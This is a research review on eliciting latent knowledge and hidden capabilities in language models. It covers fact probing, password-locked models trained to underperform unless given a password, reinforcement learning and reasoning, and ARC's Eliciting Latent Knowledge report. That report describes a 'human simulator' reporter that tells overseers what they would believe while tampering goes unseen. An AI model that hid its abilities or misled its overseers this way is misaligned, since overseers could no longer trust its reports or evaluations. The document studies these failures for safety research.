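However, an experiment by Shin and colleagues had shown that BERT was using something from its pretraining. They gave BERT a sentence stating a fact and asked it to complete a second sentence with the same fact. They then made the first sentence false, for example by changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. With hand-written prompts, BERT's accuracy fell from 69 to 28 percent, while an ordinary extraction system did as well as before. BERT must already have had some expectation about the answer, though this could have been a general association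 between Japanese names and Japanese cities.

So the simple form of the lower-bound argument doesn't hold for trained prompts. A right answer shows that the model and the prompt together contain enough information to produce it, and some of that information may come from the prompt. Prompt search began as a way to reveal what a model already knew, but it ended up supplying some of the information itself, which "elicitation" was supposed to exclude.

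All of these papers came out before ARC's December 2021 report, so none of them could have used its sense of the phrase.

### Lists of examples instead of prompts

One way to keep a prompt's wording from giving away part of the answer is to replace the sentence with a list of examples, as Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*. To ask when Einstein was born, they would give the model something like "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. Nothing in the prompt mentions birth, so the model has to work out the relation from the pairs. They found that models needed many examples to do this reliably, and settled on 50.

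They call the task the "latent knowledge estimation problem", which is nearly the term education researchers use for students. Here "latent" means that facts are embedded in the model's parameters, and the problem is to estimate how many there are, using only information extracted from the model.

Wu and colleagues had three criticisms of earlier work. The first was that prompts can leak information. Jiang and colleagues had found that "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y", but the word "elected" rules out answers such as "professor". The second was that a model may have stored a fact but misinterpret the question. The third was that a prompt tuned for one model may work poorly for another, which makes comparisons unfair.

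They compared their lists with hand-written and mined prompts on 12 relations and four open models, all more recent than BERT. When the models answered freely, the share of facts they got right was 0.61 with lists, 0.45 with hand-written prompts and 0.32 with mined prompts. The researchers then made the models choose among 100 possible answers, to remove the effect of answering in the wrong format. The lists scored 0.78, hand-written prompts 0.71 and mined prompts 0.50.

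The advantage over hand-written prompts thus shrank from 16 points to 7 once format no longer mattered. More than half of the improvement seems to have come from showing the model what an answer should look like, which is useful but isn't the same as retrieving facts that earlier prompts couldn't. The comparison with mined prompts is also a little unfair, because Jiang and colleagues had chosen those prompts to suit BERT and similar models.

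To test whether the 50 examples teach the model anything, Wu and colleagues used lists of Nobel laureates and their birth years. Replacing 40 of 200 pairs with invented people barely changed the model's confidence in the other answers, but when 40 real laureates were given the wrong birth years, its confidence in nearby answers dropped sharply. Apparently the model was comparing the pairs with facts it had already learned, and the wrong years lowered its confidence that the list was about birth years at all.

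Wu and colleagues say that their method avoids overfitting by design. That claim seems a bit strong, because 50 correct pairs can still reveal which answers are common or that car names tend to contain the manufacturer's name. They reduced the first risk by using only relations with at least 100 different answers and taking the wrong options from the same relation.

They then tested 49 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 50 relations. The ranking of those models is no longer of much interest, but two results bear on what it means to hold knowledge. Larger models generally knew more, but they didn't know everything that smaller models in the same family knew. The largest Llama 2 model knew about 80 percent of the facts that the smallest one knew, and for the Pythia family the figure was only 40 percent.

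Models that had been fine-tuned for chat also scored lower than the originals in almost all cases. Wu and colleagues concluded that this fine-tuning reduces latent knowledge. But the scores are only lower bounds on what a model knows, so a lower score can't show that a model knows less. Shin and colleagues had made this point when one model unexpectedly did worse than another. Chat training may instead make a model worse at continuing bare lists.

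Wu and colleagues were more cautious about what their test measures in principle. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it knows that Berlin is to Germany as Paris is to France, but the test doesn't show that it knows the word "capital" for this relation. A correct answer to "What is the capital of Germany?" would show that, but not that the model recognizes the parallel with France. Which of these counts as knowing the fact is partly a matter of choice.

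### What a model half knows

When a model answers wrongly, testers may also miss what it knows because they usually look only at its most probable answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, also looked at less probable answers by asking a model each question 50 times, sampling its words at random according to their probabilities. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of the 50 answers was right.

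Their facts were code numbers from medical databases, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Each term has only one right code, and a model is unlikely to guess seven digits correctly. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, gave the right code for 22 of 800 medical terms, or 2.8 percent.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 passes, testing it after each one. The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn the facts it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn the others. By the end it had learned 98.4 percent of the first group and 69.7 percent of the second. Where the latent knowledge was stronger, with at least 5 of the 50 early answers right, the model needed only one pass on average.

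A term might be easy to learn just because it is common in medical writing. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for this with a statistical model that included three measures of how common each term and its code were. At any given point in training, the language model was still about 2.7 times as likely to learn a fact if it had latent knowledge of it. They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but this ratio compares facts with and without latent knowledge, while the ratio for one of the other measures, the number of diseases linked to a term in the database, was 2.4 for each standard deviation. A large difference in that number could easily matter more than latent knowledge.

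They also tested whether training on some facts could bring out others. They fine-tuned the model on 400 codes for genes' functions and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. The model got only 22 of these right at any stage, and nearly all of those were facts it had latent knowledge of. This looks like elicitation in the strict sense, because the training data didn't contain the answers. It resembles Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a few demonstrations can restore a hidden skill, though the effect here is much smaller.

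But the researchers counted a fact once the model first got it right, even if it later got it wrong again. Fine-tuning was also disruptive, as 24 of the 43 codes the model had known at the start became wrong at some stage. When the right answer is already ranked near the top, almost any disturbance might occasionally push it into first place.

This work partly addresses the difficulty of telling whether fine-tuning has elicited a fact or taught it. A tester can sample the model before fine-tuning to see which facts are already weakly present. The line between present and absent is arbitrary, though, since a model that gives no right answers in 50 attempts might give one in 500.

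### Taking the facts out of the training data

In all of the experiments so far, the researchers had to infer where the model's answers came from. Oji, Braun and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden removed much of this uncertainty by controlling the model's training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), they started with a model trained only on English text and computer code, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Persian. They wanted to know whether facts the model had learned in English would become available in Persian.

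Such a model could answer a Persian question correctly by carrying the fact over from English, recalling it from the Persian text, or guessing it from a cue such as an Iranian-sounding name. Zhong and colleagues had struggled to separate similar possibilities. Oji and colleagues tried to block the last two, leaving only transfer from English.

To block learning from Persian, they chose 500 facts and made several edited versions of the Persian text. In one, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and physics. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones, so that the model would see the subject's name without learning anything about the subject. They trained a separate model on each version. To check that any difference wasn't just due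 to having less text, they also trained a model on text with a similar amount deleted at random but everything relevant to the facts kept.

To make guessing harder, they had the models choose among five plausible answers. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong options were other major Iranian cities. For comparison, they also picked wrong options at random from the other answers for the same relation.

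In the strictest condition, a large majority of the facts that the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. The model scored considerably better when the wrong options were random, which suggests that guessing from names can inflate newer models' scores much as it did BERT's. Deleting only the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its object did not remove all trace of the fact. Facts about subjects that appear often in English were the most likely to carry over, and facts about rare Persian subjects hardly carried over at all.

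The models had only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian use different scripts and share little vocabulary, so larger models or closer languages might do better. Still, this is an unusually well-controlled case of a model that holds a fact and doesn't show it. The same model can pick the right answer in English and fail in Persian, and the researchers know it couldn't have learned the answer from the Persian text. A tester who asked only in Persian would conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

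## Experiments on eliciting capabilities

A model's skills, like its knowledge of facts, may show under one prompt and not another. When a model solves a problem it failed under a different prompt, researchers say that the better prompt "elicits" the skill. This assumes that the model already had the skill, which is harder to establish than knowledge of a fact because there is no single stored answer to look for.

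### From facts to skills

In October 2020, 14 months before ARC published its report, Shin and colleagues claimed in *AutoPrompt* that language models have an inherent ability to classify sentiment. As with facts, though, some of the apparent ability could have come from the labeled examples the researchers used to choose their prompts.

The best-known use of "elicit" for a skill is in the title of *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which Wei and colleagues released in January 2022, a month after the ARC report. Their prompts contained a few sample problems with step-by-step solutions. Given a new problem, a large model wrote its own steps and reached the right answer more often than when it had to answer immediately. The samples show how to lay out a solution but don't solve the new problem, so "elicits" seems fair. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues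 got a similar improvement without samples by adding "Let's think step by step", which makes it even less likely that the prompt was teaching the model to reason. The word was already in use, so Wei and colleagues had no need to borrow it from ARC.

People who test models for dangerous abilities seem to have adopted the word "elicit" later. When Greenblatt and colleagues argued in 2024 for using fine-tuning in such tests, the earliest evaluation documents they cited for the idea were from 2023: an essay by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and policies from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. They cited work from as early as 2020 for the underlying observation that prompting doesn't reliably get a model's best performance. The phrase "capability elicitation" may have been in use before 2023, since a bibliography can date it only roughly. Still, of these uses of "elicit" for skills, only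 the one in *AutoPrompt* clearly came before the 2021 report.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a new prompt or fine-tuning improves a model, the number of examples it needed is one clue to whether it already had the ability. A single worked solution contains very little information about programming in general, so a model that programs well after seeing one could probably program before. Researchers can also sample the original model many times to see whether it ever succeeds, or train it on unrelated data. If that training works about as well as training on the task, the ability can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

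Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models make it possible to check these tests, because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues started with a capable model, such as a 7-billion-parameter programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and fine-tuned it on two kinds of examples. When the prompt began and ended with a password, the model learned to give strong answers. Otherwise, it learned to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters. The researchers had first trained the weak model to copy the strong one so that it would at least attempt the problems.

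The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80 percent of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model couldn't simply respond to any out-of-place sentence.

The main experiments covered four tasks: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on one set of problems without using the password, then measured what share of a separate set it answered correctly. The locked model's scores without and with the password served as the floor and ceiling, so a method that reached the ceiling had recovered everything the researchers had hidden.

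For most tasks, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and fine-tuning on 512 good demonstrations, mostly written by GPT-4, worked only slightly better than fine-tuning on four. MMLU was the exception and needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer is less informative than a whole program and easier to memorize.

In the MMLU experiment, the model had the knowledge, since it could use it when given the password, but eliciting that knowledge still took hundreds of examples. Needing hundreds of examples is therefore not good evidence that a model lacked an ability, though success after a handful is good evidence that the ability was already there.

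Unlocking performance in one area also helped unlock it in others. Demonstrations from one part of the math problems restored performance on the rest, and this usually worked even when each part had its own password. In a model with both coding and math locked, training on one improved performance on the other. This is hard to explain as teaching, because code examples contain little algebra.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below its own ceiling, and more demonstrations didn't help. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, such as Anthropic's, which tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining faulty programs,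 even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. In the simplest version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining programs. It did much worse on math. The locked model was imitating a billion-parameter model that rarely solved math problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

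One result suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile. On two of the four tasks, training the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved its score, even though the locked model was already giving answers of that kind. The researchers concluded that this effect could explain only a small part of their main results. They also trained tiny models locked from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

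A hidden ability that arises naturally could be harder to elicit than one locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the skill, which probably made it easier to elicit. They also did not try to imitate a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to fine-tuning.

### What instruction tuning adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues text instead of answering requests. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may produce "Give me a recipe for cake". Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, fixes this. In 2023 and 2024, several groups found that surprisingly little instruction tuning was needed.

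Some of the early evidence was weak. In *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tuned on 0.5 percent of a large instruction dataset, the model averaged 56.6 percent accuracy, compared with 54.1 percent when tuned on the full dataset and 39.2 percent without tuning. But 0.5 percent of the dataset was 16,000 examples, enough to teach a small model something. Using 5 percent of the dataset, all of it relevant to the task, raised accuracy to 63.0 percent, so the smaller sample evidently hadn't brought out everything the model could do.

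Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, ran a more convincing experiment. They trained two models on about a thousand good answers with the requests removed. They also trained the models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. A language model then compared each trained model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a normally instruction-tuned version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

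| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B (%) | Win rate, OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Math word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems would write a biography in ordinary prose when asked, which the poems can't have taught it to do. Hewitt and colleagues also got a 24.4 percent win rate from Llama-2 without further training. They combined its predictions with three handwritten rules, which gradually made it more likely to stop, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

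They also checked whether the untuned models could already match answers to requests. Llama-2 gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different request 80.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning. The untuned model seems to have been able to match answers to requests, but it gave other continuations a higher probability than either answer.

None of the narrow tasks came close to 50 percent, and training on chess had almost no effect, so not every kind of training works. Llama-2 may also have seen instructions during pretraining, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any.

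Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that instruction tuning doesn't add to a model's knowledge or skill. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. At each word of a tuned model's answer, they checked how likely the original model would have been to choose the same word. After LoRA, the two models mostly agreed, except near the beginnings of sentences. Full fine-tuning changed the model's choices throughout, and the changes tended to make its answers worse. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples was more factual and useful than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000.

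Ghosh and colleagues limited this conclusion to the open instruction datasets of the time and warned against extending it to fine-tuning in general. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 beat all the models they had tuned. They attributed this to either reinforcement learning or better data, so it remained unclear what reinforcement learning had contributed.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

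Companies now train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This training produces large gains in math and programming, and many people believed it gave models new reasoning abilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

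pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds is about 92 percent. Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 1 to 60 percent therefore greatly helps someone who takes the first answer but only slightly helps someone who can check 256.

One study compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the first-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Training appeared to make the model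 favor approaches that usually worked and try fewer of the unusual ones that occasionally succeeded.

The original models may have guessed some of their correct numerical answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model had valid solutions to 23 of 25. Results were similar on programming problems, where guessing would almost never produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

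They also tested a model trained on solutions that a stronger model had written, a process called distillation. This model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. This control shows that pass@k can detect a new ability when there is one.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a formal argument for the same view, that this kind of training has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct answer. That is true, but "never" is a strong condition. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. As with facts, whether the original model "has" an ability depends on how many attempts count. Yue and colleagues stopped at numbers that are practical to run, up to 1,024 in most cases.

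The usefulness of a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts also depends on whether the user can recognize the success. Someone attacking a computer system may find it nearly as useful as a model that succeeds every time, because it is obvious when an attack has worked. The model is of little use to someone who wants the answer to a hard question and can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

Later work has found cases where reinforcement learning does seem to expand what a model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) examined models that use tools such as search over several steps, and varied both the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed. The trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result for math. Training mainly improved how the model combined the information it found, rather than what it searched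 for. It did so by favoring strategies the original model already had, so even this gain is partly selection among existing strategies. But a model that can reliably chain together steps it could previously manage only one at a time can, in practice, do something new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem of having no successes to reinforce. The method uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, and gives the model a little help from a teacher on selected problems. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can take over. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the new reasoning comes from a teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

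For small models and easy problems, elicitation still explains most of the gain from training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent per attempt. Short training mostly improved the format of the model's answers, and longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

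*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still calls it a matter of debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The evidence so far fits a compromise: it mostly makes existing abilities reliable on short, self-contained problems, and adds more on tasks with many steps.

### Elicitation without labels

Demonstrations and graded attempts both need a person or system that can recognize a good answer. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this need by fine-tuning models on labels the models had produced themselves.

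Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together. Suppose the task is to mark claims as true or false. ICM prefers labels that the model could have predicted from all the others, and penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as true. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

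where α sets how much weight the first part gets. The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes keeps it even if U falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

ICM was almost as accurate as training on correct labels. It scored 77.0 percent on checking math solutions, compared with 78.1 for training on correct labels, and 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0. On judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, ICM scored 68.0 percent, while training on labels from paid annotators scored 65.5.

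Wen and colleagues also chose a task at which models are much better than people: deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. People got about 60 percent right. ICM reached 79.7 percent, close to the 80.5 percent from training on correct labels. This looks like progress toward eliciting what people can't check, though the correct answers were still known here because the bloggers had stated their gender.

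The researchers also designed a task to defeat ICM, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. The model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, so there was nothing to elicit. This failure is reassuring, because a method that "elicited" the researchers' arbitrary preference would have to be getting it from somewhere other than the model.

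Another control, in which Wen and colleagues made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, is harder to interpret. Those labels worked less well. Wen and colleagues suspected that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own understanding of the task. That helps when the model's understanding is roughly right, but ICM could also faithfully elicit a wrong idea. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work, which is that they favor labels the pretrained model can describe compactly and so guard against fitting accidents in the data. However, common human errors can also have compact descriptions.

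Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual tests were too easy. Fabien Roger worked on this paper as well as on Wen and colleagues' paper and the password experiments, so the criticism comes partly from someone involved in the earlier work. The team tested a method similar to ICM that needs less computation, several kinds of probe, and training on easy questions in the hope that it would carry over to hard ones.

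They made the tests more difficult in three ways:

- They added something more conspicuous than truth. In some math problems, for example, the prompt described a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.
- They made the training examples lopsided. When the task was to spot malicious computer commands, as many as 100 percent of the training examples were harmless.
- They mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

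No method reliably handled any of these. With statements by politicians, most methods did well when the question was about political leaning and badly when it was about factual accuracy, because the model represented political leaning more strongly and the methods found that instead. Combining several methods only partly helped. Someone without the correct labels that Canavan and colleagues had would see a coherent set of answers and could not tell whether they were right.

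### How evaluators draw the line

Organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, use definitions that refer to how much effort it would take to reach an ability. They mostly avoid asking whether the ability was there all along.

The term now covers almost any method that improves on simply asking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice to judge answers, has a section on improving "capability elicitation". The section describes fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 72 records of how the study's two best human participants had done their research. The fine-tuning may have revealed an ability to do research that the model already had, or taught it two people's habits, and a better score wouldn't be enough to tell which.

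The difference still matters for safety, according to Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability cheaply, while teaching a new one takes more information. They propose measuring that information in bits. Before the model trains on each example, record how badly it predicts the answer, then subtract how badly the finished model predicts new answers:

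excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models are trained to answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end up almost always right. If the first model improves sharply after five examples, it has absorbed about 5 bits of information. If the second improves gradually over 2,000 examples, with an average excess loss of half a bit, it has absorbed about 1,000 bits. The first result looks like elicitation and the second like teaching, even though both models began and ended with the same scores.

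A low number suggests elicitation only if the model has improved, because training on random labels also gives a result near zero, as there is nothing general to learn. Early in training, learning the expected answer format adds bits that are unrelated to the skill. What the model learns about rare inputs barely affects the total, which is a problem for evaluators because few questions may call for a dangerous ability. Donoway and colleagues worked out these points in simplified examples, not in tests of dangerous abilities.

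Based on their password experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune even when they have only a few demonstrations, because a few can be enough to keep them from greatly underestimating a model's capabilities. They add that reinforcement learning can often improve a model's performance beyond the best available demonstration.

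## The problem defined in the 2021 report

A password-locked model is a good test of elicitation because the researchers know what they have hidden. Christiano and colleagues were interested in cases where nobody knows what is hidden. Their report is theoretical and includes no experiments. It describes an imaginary building, proposes ways to train an AI to be honest about what happens inside the building, and looks for ways each proposal could fail.

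### The predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault has three parts, none of which checks the diamond itself. The *predictor* is a model that predicts the camera's footage. A second model, trained on people's reactions to such footage, rates how good a predicted future looks. A search procedure evaluates many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best rating.

Christiano and colleagues favored the obvious remedy, adding more cameras, but didn't want to rely on it because a sufficiently clever plan might get around every camera. They also thought it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

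The report favors questioning the predictor. In its simplified picture, the predictor first infers what will happen in the building and then turns this into video. The reporter, which is trained to answer questions, branches off after the first stage, so it can use whatever the predictor has inferred. Its training questions are about scenes in which a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice.

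To work out what a reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the diamond's location, and arrows show which variables depend on which. Anyone who knows the values of some nodes can calculate probabilities for the others.

The two nets can have very different nodes. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and picks the value that matches. The human simulator instead uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person would conclude.

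Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that no real neural network is this tidy. But a predictor could work partly like this, and they wanted a training method that wouldn't fail if it did.

### A tie on 10,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people write 10,000 training questions about scenes they fully understand, and both reporters answer every one correctly. Later there are 100 cases of tampering that no person could detect from the video.

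| Reporter | Correct on 10,000 training questions | Correct on 100 cases of hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 0 |

Training tries to minimize a number called the loss. If the loss here is the share of wrong answers, it is zero for both reporters, and nothing in the data favors either of them. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

odds after training = odds before training × (chance that a direct translator gets all 10,000 right ÷ chance that a human simulator does)

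Both chances are 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who first thought the two reporters equally likely should still think so after 10,000 correct answers.

An engineer could try 500 wordings of "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and keep the one with the highest score, but this wouldn't make a human simulator honest, because it would answer each wording as a person would. Some unusual wording might conceivably make a less rigid model switch to honest answers, but the engineer couldn't tell, because the score was already perfect.

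More labels of the same kind don't help either, because both reporters would also get the next million easy questions right. Labels for the hard cases could make things worse. If people unknowingly labeled the 100 cases of tampering as safe and added them to the training set, the direct translator's correct answers would disagree with 100 of the 10,100 labels, a loss of about 1 percent. The human simulator's loss would still be zero, so training would now favor it.

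A benchmark of checkable questions could give a human simulator a higher score than an honest reporter. The honest reporter might score 97 percent because its predictor is slightly inaccurate, while the human simulator scores 100 percent by copying the graders' judgments.

More of the same data can't break the tie between the reporters. One way to break it is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Another is to make training favor one reporter based on something other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of each.

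### The builder and the breaker

They tested their ideas with a game for two players, which one researcher can also play alone:

1. The *builder* proposes a training strategy.
2. The *breaker* describes a possible situation, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should find in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
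5. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs another story. If it fails, the builder needs another strategy.

In a valid counterexample from the breaker, the model can interpret the question and has the knowledge to answer it correctly, but gives a clearly wrong answer. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake counts as theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a poor counterexample because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond was still there.

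The first serious proposal was to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the question wrong, so it no longer scores as well as one that reports what the model knows.

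The breaker replied with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would catch everything the operator could devise, but would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder then suggested having AI assistants teach people the missing science. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, and this might discover some things far more efficiently than any process of explanation could. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the cost of training the original system, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. So the builder proposed searching directly for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. The breaker answered that the best net might have no node for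 "diamond", in which case the person would predict the video extremely well but have no idea how to answer the question.

The other family of proposals added a penalty to the loss. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary that maps the predictor's nodes to the human ones, so penalizing complexity might favor the translator. However, the dictionary may get longer as the predictor gets bigger, while the model of human reasoning doesn't. If so, for a large enough predictor, the penalty would favor the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

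Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising. The direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, so they couldn't rule out that it would need less computation than the human simulator on some set of training questions.

They also looked for odd patterns across many answers. In one of their examples, a harmless-looking feature of the actions is a step in corrupting the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent and the chance that the diamond will look safe at 50 percent. A person who doesn't understand the feature would put these at 1 and 2 percent. If the diamond did look safe, that person would think tampering and a successful defense were equally likely.

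The human simulator combines the predictor's video with the person's reasoning. It therefore gives tampering and a successful defense a probability of 25 percent each (0.5 × 0.5). It gives both happening only 0.5 percent, though two unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator treats the two as unrelated, with probabilities of 49 and 1 percent. A checker could penalize the simulator's suspicious pattern without knowing what had happened in any single case. The breaker answered that a reporter could learn to make its stories look consistent. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this argument was "very far from watertight", so the approach may still be viable.

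### Why the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that produces an honest reporter no matter how the predictor works internally. One plausible failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a strategy. They feared that a method that worked on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Testing an idea on paper is also much quicker than running an experiment, and some of the situations that worried them could not yet arise with the models of 2021.

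The game rejects any method that fails in the worst case, even if it might work well on real models. The report considered it plausible that training on easy questions would succeed, since the predictor has to understand the situation anyway and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would substantially change the picture.

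They also described what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one of them reported tampering. They reasoned that a bad reporter would most likely say what a person would say, so even a single report of tampering deserves attention.

### The report's forerunners

In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to "ontology identification". An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world contains, such as atoms or diamonds. Christiano and colleagues gave much of the credit for the problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had worked on it long before.

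They considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but decided on a new term, partly because it would be "more evocative for an audience thinking primarily about ML" (machine learning). In giving this reason, they weren't claiming to have invented the phrase "latent knowledge" or the practice of eliciting it. They apparently picked words that would mean something to machine-learning researchers, some of whom had been using very similar words for two years.

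The report's comparison with related work covers several other problems:

- The *pointers problem*, which John Wentworth had written about, asks what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model. Christiano and colleagues considered this essentially the same as ontology identification.
- Work on *environment goals* tries to reward an AI for what happens in the world instead of what its sensors record. Research on sensor tampering has the same concern.
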